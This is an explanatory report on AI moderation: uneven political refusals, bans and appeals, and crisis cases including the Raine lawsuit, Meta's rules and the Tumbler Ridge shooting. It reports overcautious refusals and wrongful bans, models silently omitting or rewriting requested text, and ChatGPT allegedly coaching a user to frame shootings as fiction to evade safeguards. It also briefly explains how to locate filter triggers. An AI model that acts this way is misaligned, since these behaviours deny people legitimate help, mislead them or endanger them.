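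Counting open refusals also misses some of the text that models withhold. When asked in April 2025 to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead called the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offered a summary or removed passages. The monitoring study did not count such answers as refusals, so part of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 may come from leaving things out instead of refusing openly.

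### Which of the tested models have successors

Many of these results describe earlier models. By the Oversight Board's test in March 2026, four of the models in the 2025 free-speech test had newer versions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 succeeded GPT-4.1 during the monitoring study.

Newer models have come out since the Board's study too. Researchers who tested moderation on Bluesky in 2026 used Gemini 3.5, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Older versions can remain available to developers after a newer one is released, so some products may still use them.

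Newer models still refuse unevenly across topics. *Framing the Narrative* gave models political requests along with a short biography of an imaginary user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the requests about abortion but only 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. GPT-6 Luna also refused requests about abortion most often, at 17%. The refusal rate of the older Llama 3.1 8B also varied by 17 percentage points depending on the user's stated race.

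### Whether uneven refusals show that rules are unclear

Unclear rules can cause uneven refusals, because models tend to respond differently from one another when two values conflict in a request. But other causes can produce the same pattern, and a better-worded policy would not remove all of them.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 15 flyer requests about the Thai, Saudi and Chinese leaders and none of the 10 about Trump and King Charles, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also refused two of five requests about Japan's prime minister and four of five about Taiwan's president, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

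Training data is harder to rule out as a cause, because models may learn from text that governments have already shaped. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. The Oversight Board used only English, so it could not make this comparison.

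Some restrictions are probably deliberate. Chinese rules require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's refusals on sensitive Chinese topics were both frequent and very stable. Over the summer of 2025, DeepSeek gave a mixture of refusals and other answers for only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. That stability suggests a settled rule, even if the law behind it is vague. Users may object to such a rule, but clearer wording would not stop the refusals.

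Local law could also affect refusals indirectly. Criticising Saudi Arabia's crown prince is legal in Australia, and the Board warns that models may be less willing to help protesters in Brisbane criticise foreign governments. But its flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned and did not mention Australia. A refusal could therefore reflect a reasonable concern that the user might hand out the flyer in Saudi Arabia and be arrested. Models refused limericks less often than flyers, and the limerick prompt did not mention a protest. A request for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane would test the Board's concern more directly.

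Some differences between providers are legitimate choices. One company may want its model to stay out of politics, while another may want it to answer almost anything. GPT-5.2 refused to criticize permissive and restrictive jurisdictions at nearly the same rate, which is at least consistent with a general policy of caution. It is harder to defend a model that cites a rule covering all leaders but applies it mainly to some.

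Different tests could help separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Chance | Many repetitions of each request |
| Training data | Tests in several languages, and of the same model before and after safety training |
| Deliberate restriction | Internal guidelines, records of changes and government requests |
| Local law or concern for safety | Requests that vary the user's location and the protest's location separately |
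| General caution | Comparison with equally harmful requests that are not political |
| Unclear rule | Several readers applying the actual rule to the same requests, then a new test after the developer rewrites the rule and retrains the model |

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares Chinese and American models' refusals of political requests, using non-political requests as a baseline. Suppose the Chinese models' refusal rate were 20 percentage points higher than the American models' for political requests, and 15 points higher for non-political requests of similar severity. Only the five-point difference between those gaps would be specific to politics.

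Another approach is to ask a model about two versions of the same situation. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this for international conflicts and counts how often a model fully refuses only one version. This happened in 18% of pairs for one Qwen3.5 model, 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and none for Google's Gemma 4. A one-sided response does not necessarily show a preference for a country, because models sometimes reject one version's premise. The paper suggests training models to analyse hypothetical situations as stated, which is a different remedy from correcting political bias.

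The evidence about countries is also mixed. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested older models and found that each model's refusals were similar across countries. Overall refusal rates seemed to depend on the developers' safety methods, not on model size. The Oversight Board used different models and requests, so both results can be right.

Outsiders can run most of these tests, but only the companies have the internal guidelines and the records of changes. The Board wants the companies to publish how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a law or company policy has influenced an answer. According to Tang, several of the companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the study.

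## What happens to users who are blocked, warned or banned

Users who are banned can lose paid access, work in progress and years of stored conversations, while those who are refused usually lose only one answer. Providers often explain refusals and bans in general terms, so users may have to guess which rule they broke before they can dispute the decision.

### From refusal to appeal

| Step | What the user may learn | What the user can lose |
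|---|---|---|
| Refusal, error message or blurred image | That the request may break the rules, or only that the system cannot help | The answer or image |
| Warning | That the account's activity raises a concern | Nothing yet, but further violations can lead to a ban |
| Suspension or ban | A broad category, a general reference to the policies, or nothing | Access, paid time, credit and stored conversations |
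| Appeal | Whether it succeeded, sometimes without a reason | The last way back into the account |

Users are not always blocked, warned and banned in that order. OpenAI gives warnings only for "certain policy violations", so it bans some users without one. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, the severity of a violation and any earlier violations as factors in choosing a penalty.

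OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance for users to change their behavior. Either the user's prompt or the model's output can trigger one, so a user could get a warning if a harmless prompt happens to produce a nude image.

Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break its policy. For developers who build products on Claude, the warnings depend on activity across the whole account, so a company could receive one because of what its customers typed.

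Ban notices can be just as general. OpenAI says it "may notify" users of its reasons, which is not a promise to do so. *My OpenAI account is deactivated* (2025), a user's post on the company's forum, quotes an email that referred only to "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies". OpenAI's help page lists possible reasons for a ban, including sexual content and an unfinished identity check, but someone with only that email cannot tell which one applies.

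This makes it harder to appeal. OpenAI asks users to supply relevant context about how they used the service, but they can't do that properly unless they know what the company objected to. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a security tester whose customers pay for simulated attacks described receiving two warnings. OpenAI withdrew one after the tester explained the work, but upheld the other. The tester did not know what had triggered the later warning, so could not tell whether the work had changed or the reviewer had read the rule differently.

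Some users have trouble reaching the appeal form. OpenAI prefers users to appeal through a link in the ban email and offers a separate form to people who cannot open that email. Anyone who never received an email has to start with the help-centre chat. Anthropic's form works only when the user is logged in to the banned account. Users can export their data from the same screen, although Anthropic may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

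### What users reported on Reddit

Gao and colleagues found few clear appeal routes in providers' policies. They also studied what Reddit users wrote about moderation by generative AI tools. In October 2024 they searched seven forums for 16 words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. The discussions covered creative work with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot.

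The users' examples suggested that all six tools generally blocked malicious requests, such as those for pornography, scams or hate speech. Users of three tools welcomed this. One was glad that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would not make fake pictures that someone could use as evidence of adultery. But the researchers also found six kinds of failure:

| Failure | Tools | What a user reported |
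|---|---|---|
| False positives | 5 of 6 | DALL-E rejected the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait |
| Inconsistent decisions | 5 of 6 | Copilot blocked a wedding of Batman and Catwoman but drew one of Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes |
| Context ignored | 6 of 6 | ChatGPT's restrictions did not allow for the fighting that a medieval story needs |
| Poor explanations | 5 of 6 | Gemini refused to write a relaxation video script with finger snaps because it could be dangerous |
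| Unclear criteria | 3 of 6 | Midjourney's rule about naked breasts did not make clear whether a male torso was acceptable |
| Weak appeals | 3 of 6 | OpenAI took five months to restore an account |

The user who waited five months had been banned over images made with DALL-E and described such bans as the result of "innocent mistakes". Other people never received a reply to their appeals. When a Midjourney user appealed against a blocked prompt, the reply said that the company's "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably breaking its standards, but did not explain the original decision.

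Unclear penalties also discouraged people from making requests. One former DALL-E user would drop ideas for fear of triggering an arbitrary warning, and eventually stopped using the tool. Another complained that every rejected prompt counted towards a hidden "ban" counter, while OpenAI did not reveal which words to avoid. A provider's error rates cannot capture this form of over-blocking, because the user never sends the request.

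Many users had their own explanations for inconsistent decisions. Some blamed chance, while others suspected secret rules or thought that ChatGPT treated people differently based on their past behaviour. The two comic-book weddings fit several of these theories. The user had no way to find out whether Copilot had a list that included only the more famous characters, or whether the same request might have passed on a second attempt.

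These posts are not a representative sample of users' experience. People are more likely to post about a ban than about using a tool without problems, and search terms such as "censor" tend to find complaints. The sample also depended on which tools people discussed, with only seven relevant posts found about Perplexity. The numbers in the table show how many tools had users who reported each problem, not how often it happened. The finding that malicious requests generally failed has the same weakness, since people who got forbidden content may have had reason not to post about it.

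In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026) used language models to sort 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps by topic. The best version of their method was 91% accurate in a manual check. Early reviews about content policy and censorship focused on trust and privacy, while later ones focused more on censorship and bias. The researchers also studied 762 reviews closely and identified balancing moderation with creative freedom as one of three main challenges for developers.

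Reviewers also choose whether to write, so this study has some of the same bias as the Reddit one. A complaint about censorship does not show that an app made a mistake, because the user may have asked for something that its rules clearly prohibited.

### Bans that OpenAI admitted were wrong

A user's description of a ban is rarely enough to show that the ban was wrong, because outsiders cannot see the provider's evidence. Two episodes in 2026 are better documented because OpenAI admitted its mistakes.

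On 23 October, OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher known online as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been reverse engineering a Samsung television they owned, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The ban also removed access to about $500 in credit. The research was of some public interest because it concerned how the televisions collect audio and screenshots for advertising, as Borja (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*.

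OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. Before that, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that Codex, the company's coding tool, had never prohibited reverse engineering. Roon described the blocks as mostly accidental and blamed the difficulty of deciding where to draw the line. Puri (2026) also reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* that OpenAI called the blocks accidental and that Anthropic's Claude Code had restricted some similar work.

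If roon was right about the rule, this was over-blocking. The term "Cyber Abuse" does little to prevent such mistakes, because people use the same techniques to study their own television and to break into someone else's. OpenAI's apology did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, so it gave other researchers little guidance. Some may move to models they can download and run themselves, because no provider can cut off their access. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, suggests that such models are the future of hacking one's own devices.

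The other episode was a technical fault, not a disputed reading of a rule. OpenAI reported on its status page that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's copy of the timeline, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), dates the incident to 5 June and puts its length at 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI then had to restore the affected users' access and repair their subscriptions and credits.

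That fault showed why a provider needs a way to reopen appeals, though clearer rules would not have prevented it. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained that OpenAI had rejected an early appeal as final while people who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff replied that this ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually, so the post is weak evidence of a wrongful ban. But staff also confirmed that they could not reverse a final decision or start a second review. Under that rule, a user who appeals before engineers discover a fault could end up worse off than one who waits.

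When rvarella asked about rejected appeals in *Account Deactivated*, support staff invited anyone who had lost an account during the incident to open a support ticket. Regaining an account does not always restore everything. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user whose ban OpenAI reversed later that month found that their paid subscription had become a free one.

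Other cases remain unresolved. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter described losing an account after pasting in the CVs of applicants for jobs testing security through simulated attacks. A filter could plausibly have flagged the hacking skills listed in the CVs as a plan to use them, but OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal and has not confirmed that this was the cause.

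In November 2026, several ChatGPT users reported sudden bans, including subscribers who paid $200 a month. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes one who received no notice and suspected the ban was for connecting through servers in different countries. OpenAI told another that the account was linked to one it had closed. The user denied having any other account and appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Another user lost access to notes and diaries stored in ChatGPT. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not published a general explanation or the number of people affected.

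### What the numbers of bans and appeals show

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals, so outsiders can calculate how often it reverses a ban:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
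| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The earliest figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned fewer accounts but received almost as many appeals. Percentages based on these figures are approximate because the company rounds its totals, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

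A low reversal rate may mean that nearly all the bans were correct. It may also mean that wrongly banned users did not appeal, or that reviewers rejected good appeals. Two imaginary providers show how different situations can produce identical statistics. Each bans 1 million accounts, receives 35,000 appeals and reverses 1,400 bans, all of them wrongful:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
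| Accounts wrongly banned | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 1,500 | 14,000 |
| Wrongful bans reversed | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 600 | 48,600 |

Both providers would report that 4% of appeals succeeded, even though Provider A corrects most of its mistakes and Provider B corrects fewer than 3% of its own.

Low appeal rates are also hard to interpret. Only about 3–5% of Anthropic's bans led to an appeal in each period. A spammer with thousands of accounts has little reason to contest each ban, but an honest user may not know how to appeal or may expect to fail. One Midjourney user in the Reddit study knew how to contact support about repeated false positives but thought it took too much time and effort.

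The recent jump is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, so appeals must have succeeded more often. A larger share of the bans may have been wrong, or reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. The company does not break down the totals by reason. Anthropic said its figures for late 2025, for instance, cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries as well as breaches of the usage policy.

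A better check would be for reviewers who don't know the original result to re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they disagreed with the original decisions mostly about one rule, that would also suggest the rule's wording is unclear, which appeal statistics alone cannot show. Two reviewers who share a mistaken reading would still agree, so the provider would need some reviewers from outside the team that enforces the rule.

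OpenAI's figures are harder to use for this purpose. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests for user data, but neither shows how often a ban was wrong. The company also publishes moderation data for the European Union, where users have some legal rights to challenge decisions. But its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data can count several actions against one piece of content and that warnings are classed as suspensions of service. The suspension figures therefore overstate how many people lost access.

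Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, between May and December 2025. OpenAI's data covers five services over a full year, so differences between the two companies' figures would reflect the scope of the reports more than the accuracy of the bans.

### How much to tell a blocked user

Providers have a reason to keep explanations short. Someone who learns which phrase triggered a filter can replace it and try again. Without that information, the person has to experiment, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the account.

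However, users can sometimes work out what triggered a filter in a few attempts. Suppose one of 16 phrases in a prompt triggers a simple word filter. A user can test half of the phrases, see whether the filter reacts, and then repeat the process with the half that must contain the trigger. A determined evader would need only four messages to find the phrase (2⁴ = 16). Keeping the trigger secret also wastes honest users' time. One ChatGPT user complained on Reddit of having to redo a message ten times to find the offending words, which used up much of a limited allowance.

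Keeping a filter's rules secret works better when the filter judges the meaning of a whole request, because no single phrase reveals what it blocks. Secrecy also works better when failed attempts lead to a ban, but then an honest user who rephrases a wrongly blocked request looks much like someone trying to evade the filter and risks the same penalty.

As with published policies, providers can avoid much of this conflict by explaining the rule but not how they detect violations. Different details in a notice carry different risks:

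| Detail | Use to an honest user | Use to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Shows what to dispute | Little, if the policy is already public |
| The conversation concerned | Lets the user supply missing context | Some, because it shows what the provider noticed |
| The stage that blocked the request | Shows whether the problem was the prompt or the output | Some, because it shows which check to get around |
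| Trigger words, scores and thresholds | Little, except when a single word is the problem | A great deal |

Gao and colleagues recommend telling users which stage blocked a request and which rule it may have broken. In the television case, the notice gave the category, "Cyber Abuse", but not the conduct that OpenAI objected to. A better notice might have said that OpenAI believed certain requests were attempts to access a device without its owner's permission. The researcher could then have replied with proof of purchase, without OpenAI having to reveal anything about its filter.

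The distinction between a rule and the method of detecting violations does not work when a tool simply bans a word such as "headshot", because explaining the rule reveals the method. Gao and colleagues also want providers to publish their complete lists of banned words. Publishing "headshot" would do little harm, but a list for more dangerous subjects would help people find substitutes. For those subjects, the provider would do better to write a rule about the content it wants to prevent and keep the list as one way of detecting it.

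Bans for linked accounts are also difficult to explain, because saying why a provider thinks two accounts belong to one person might reveal that it compares payment cards or devices. A reviewer who did not make the original decision could check that evidence without showing it to the user. Providers may also need to withhold or delay reasons when a notice would alert the subject of a police investigation.

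A provider can also moderate requests without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request because of national security concerns. Without such a notice, a user may mistake a restriction for the limit of what the model can do, and has no reason to appeal.

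The same problem could arise if systems handled likely false positives as Gao and colleagues propose, by masking the content, adding a warning or modifying the answer instead of blocking the request. They cite earlier research that found people were more satisfied with a partly changed task than with an unexplained refusal. A milder stabbing scene may well be better for the novelist than none. But unless the system discloses that it toned the scene down, the novelist may spend an hour rewriting the prompt to fix what looks like bad prose.

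## Protecting users in distress and under-age users

When a filter flags a message about suicide or a planned attack, the provider still has to decide how to respond. Blocking an answer may keep dangerous information from the user, but it does not help someone who is thinking of suicide or warn anyone the user plans to hurt. The provider therefore also needs a rule for what to do about each kind of danger.

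### Choices after detection

Each possible action has a cost if the system is wrong:

| Action | Cost of acting when nobody is in danger | Cost of not acting when somebody is |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious, supportive reply | A nurse or novelist gets sympathy instead of an answer | The model may encourage the person or give harmful information |
| Crisis line | An irrelevant message, which users may learn to ignore | The person may not know where to find help |
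| Pausing or ending the chat | The user loses the conversation | A harmful conversation continues |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | Nobody looks at the pattern as a whole |
| Telling a parent or chosen contact | A family learns something private, which can be dangerous in an abusive home | People who could help do not know |
| Telling the police | Officers question or search an innocent person | Possible victims get no protection |

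A provider can accept many more false alarms when showing a user a crisis line number than when calling the police. According to OpenAI's help page on crisis lines, people can use them without being in immediate danger, so showing the number too often does little harm. A detection system may therefore need a separate threshold for each action.

Ending the chat is harder to place on this scale, because it can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Claude is meant to keep talking to someone who seems likely to cause harm, while ChatGPT may cut off a user who seems fixated on violence, so the two could treat the same person in opposite ways.

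OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described separate procedures for self-harm and threats to others. If users talked about suicide, ChatGPT was supposed to respond with empathy and direct them to a crisis line, while a filter blocked answers that went against the model's safety training. If users were planning to hurt other people, the system sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account or refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, and described no human review for them.

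### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reported that he had died by suicide that April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that no safeguard ended the conversations, alerted his parents or brought in a person.

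If those figures are right, even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 alerts, so a badly chosen threshold cannot fully explain what happened. There seems to have been no rule for repeated alerts about one user.

According to Briefly's summary of Edwards' article, the family claims that OpenAI's technology could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how well the technology can identify users in danger, because language about self-harm can also come from someone quoting a song or asking about a friend.

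OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 court response. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since OpenAI points to suitable replies to individual messages, while the parents object that nobody acted on the messages as a whole.

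The parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to include changes in OpenAI's written rules. They allege that guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI replaced these in May 2024 with an instruction not to change the subject or quit the conversation. The newer rule is defensible, since a flat refusal can make a desperate person feel more alone. But a model that keeps talking also needs a way to detect when the conversation has become too dangerous for it to handle.

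OpenAI has acknowledged two relevant weaknesses, though it did not offer them as an explanation of Adam's case. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also wrote that its filter sometimes underestimated how severe content was and so failed to block it.

In their lawsuit, the parents allege that no rule required anyone to act on repeated self-harm alerts, and that the system did not reliably apply the published rule on directing users to help. These allegations, which are not court findings, involve two of the five kinds of missing guideline.

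Similar suits followed in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

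OpenAI's critics complain that a rule is missing, but Meta had a written rule that allowed the harmful behaviour. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which gave staff and contractors guidance on what its chatbots could acceptably produce. The document allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

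Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesperson told Reuters that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that Meta had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The spokesperson also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. The rule's existence and wording are therefore much better established than most claims in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The report did not show how many children had such conversations.

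The working rule was unpublished, so parents could not object to it. If Meta's explanation is correct, the rules also conflicted, because the internal examples allowed what the company's policies prohibited. An annotator who followed the examples would have labelled a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, and a model trained on such labels could have learned to write such replies.

The main problem was what the document allowed, not its vagueness. Two annotators could easily have agreed that it allowed a flirtatious message to a 14-year-old, and high agreement would have made the labels look reliable even though the rule was indefensible. The document reportedly noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. That distinction is useful for rude jokes, which a provider may tolerate without recommending, but it offers no good reason to tolerate romance with children.

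Meta soon announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The pause also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology identified as probable teenagers.

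A pause is much easier to apply than a rule about which conversations are too romantic, but it blocks harmless uses, such as practising a language with a fictional character.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were children. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

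Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken the usage policy, so OpenAI closed the account, but it made no referral because they did not find "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed that staff considered a referral.

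The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after the authorities released her name. A ban can stop someone from using a service, but it does nothing to protect people outside the service. It may also make a dangerous user harder to monitor if the provider fails to connect the new account with the old one.

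Who wanted to call the police is still in dispute. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' more specific claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. The government of British Columbia alleges that company leaders rejected such advice and argues that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. No court had tested its allegations when *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported them in September.

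OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police, but OpenAI denies it had a legal duty to do so. By November, it faced 41 lawsuits in California from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. British Columbia's premier blamed some of these on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

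One plaintiff compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California can have a duty to protect people threatened by a patient. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots, just as it protects books and video games.

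On 3 December, a federal judge refused to keep all of the shooter's chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, with some redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her ruling concerned public access and did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

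On 7 December, OpenAI again asked for the lawsuits to be dismissed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the company's count of more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The numbers support its claim that ChatGPT often resisted. However, so many refusals to one person are also a sign that something may be wrong, and a rule applied to each message separately does not take the total into account.

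The conversations also tested the exception for fiction. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, describes the flagged material as scenarios involving gun violence, which a thriller writer might also produce. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, the model helped a user exploit an exception that novelists need.

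### What counts as an imminent threat

OpenAI had a rule for telling the police about threats to others, so Tumbler Ridge was not a case of a missing rule. The difficulty was its wording, together with unpublished criteria for applying it. OpenAI's public descriptions changed only slightly over the following months:

| Description | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI "may" tell the police |
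| February 2026, explaining the June 2025 decision | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | No referral |
| April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI tells the police |

The February wording comes from 1News (2026), and the April wording from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Both use the words "imminent" and "credible", and the more important change was in how staff apply the test. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see an imminent risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI, which had not referred the June 2025 account to the police, would do so if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

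This ambiguity in the policy has unusually serious consequences. "Imminent" could mean within hours, or that the person lacks only an opportunity to act. If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, trained staff disagreed about the same account. A majority vote would be a poor way to settle such a case, because the harm from a wrong referral is so different from the harm from a missed attack.

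O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which means before the shooting. The letter does not give the date the new criteria took effect or mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold for telling the police could apply the new rule to recent bans for violence, since staff have already seen cause for concern in those cases.

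Pressure for more reporting also came from OpenAI's own employees, who had raised alarms about violent threats that the company did not report, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many dangerous users the company missed.

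### Age estimation and parental controls

Rules for teenagers work only if the provider knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI estimates age from behaviour and uses the teen version of ChatGPT when it is unsure. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reports that this version should not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. If a young user seems to be in danger, OpenAI will try to reach the parents. If it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

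An error in the age estimate can therefore affect whether the company contacts the police or a parent, as well as what content the user sees. OpenAI's stated policy in August 2025 was not to report adults who talked about harming themselves to the police. If the system mistook a 25-year-old for a teenager, that person might face a police visit that the adult policy would have ruled out. A 15-year-old whom it mistook for an adult would not get the stricter content rules, and the company would not try to reach a parent.

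Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90 of them but also places 5% of the adults in the teen version. Ten minors then get the adult version, and 45 adults get the teen version, where they make up a third of users. If the provider becomes more cautious, the system might miss only five minors but misplace 10% of adults, or 90 people. Five more minors are then protected, but 45 more adults have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

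OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, having promised new protections after the Raine suit, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Parents can link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings, but they cannot read the conversations. If the system and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify parents by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

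The alerts fill the gap that the Raine family described, but only if families link their accounts and the alerts arrive. They did not arrive in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, though the tests used only a dozen or so new accounts, too few to establish a general error rate. The tests also could not measure false alarms, which matter to a teenager who confides in ChatGPT because home is unsafe.

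### How well crisis responses work

OpenAI has published more about ChatGPT's replies to people in distress than about its decisions to alert someone. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. This figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 40% to 30% of responses or from 4% to 3%.

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, these rates don't measure how the models perform in ordinary use.

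The company also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Even a small failure rate could affect thousands of them each week.

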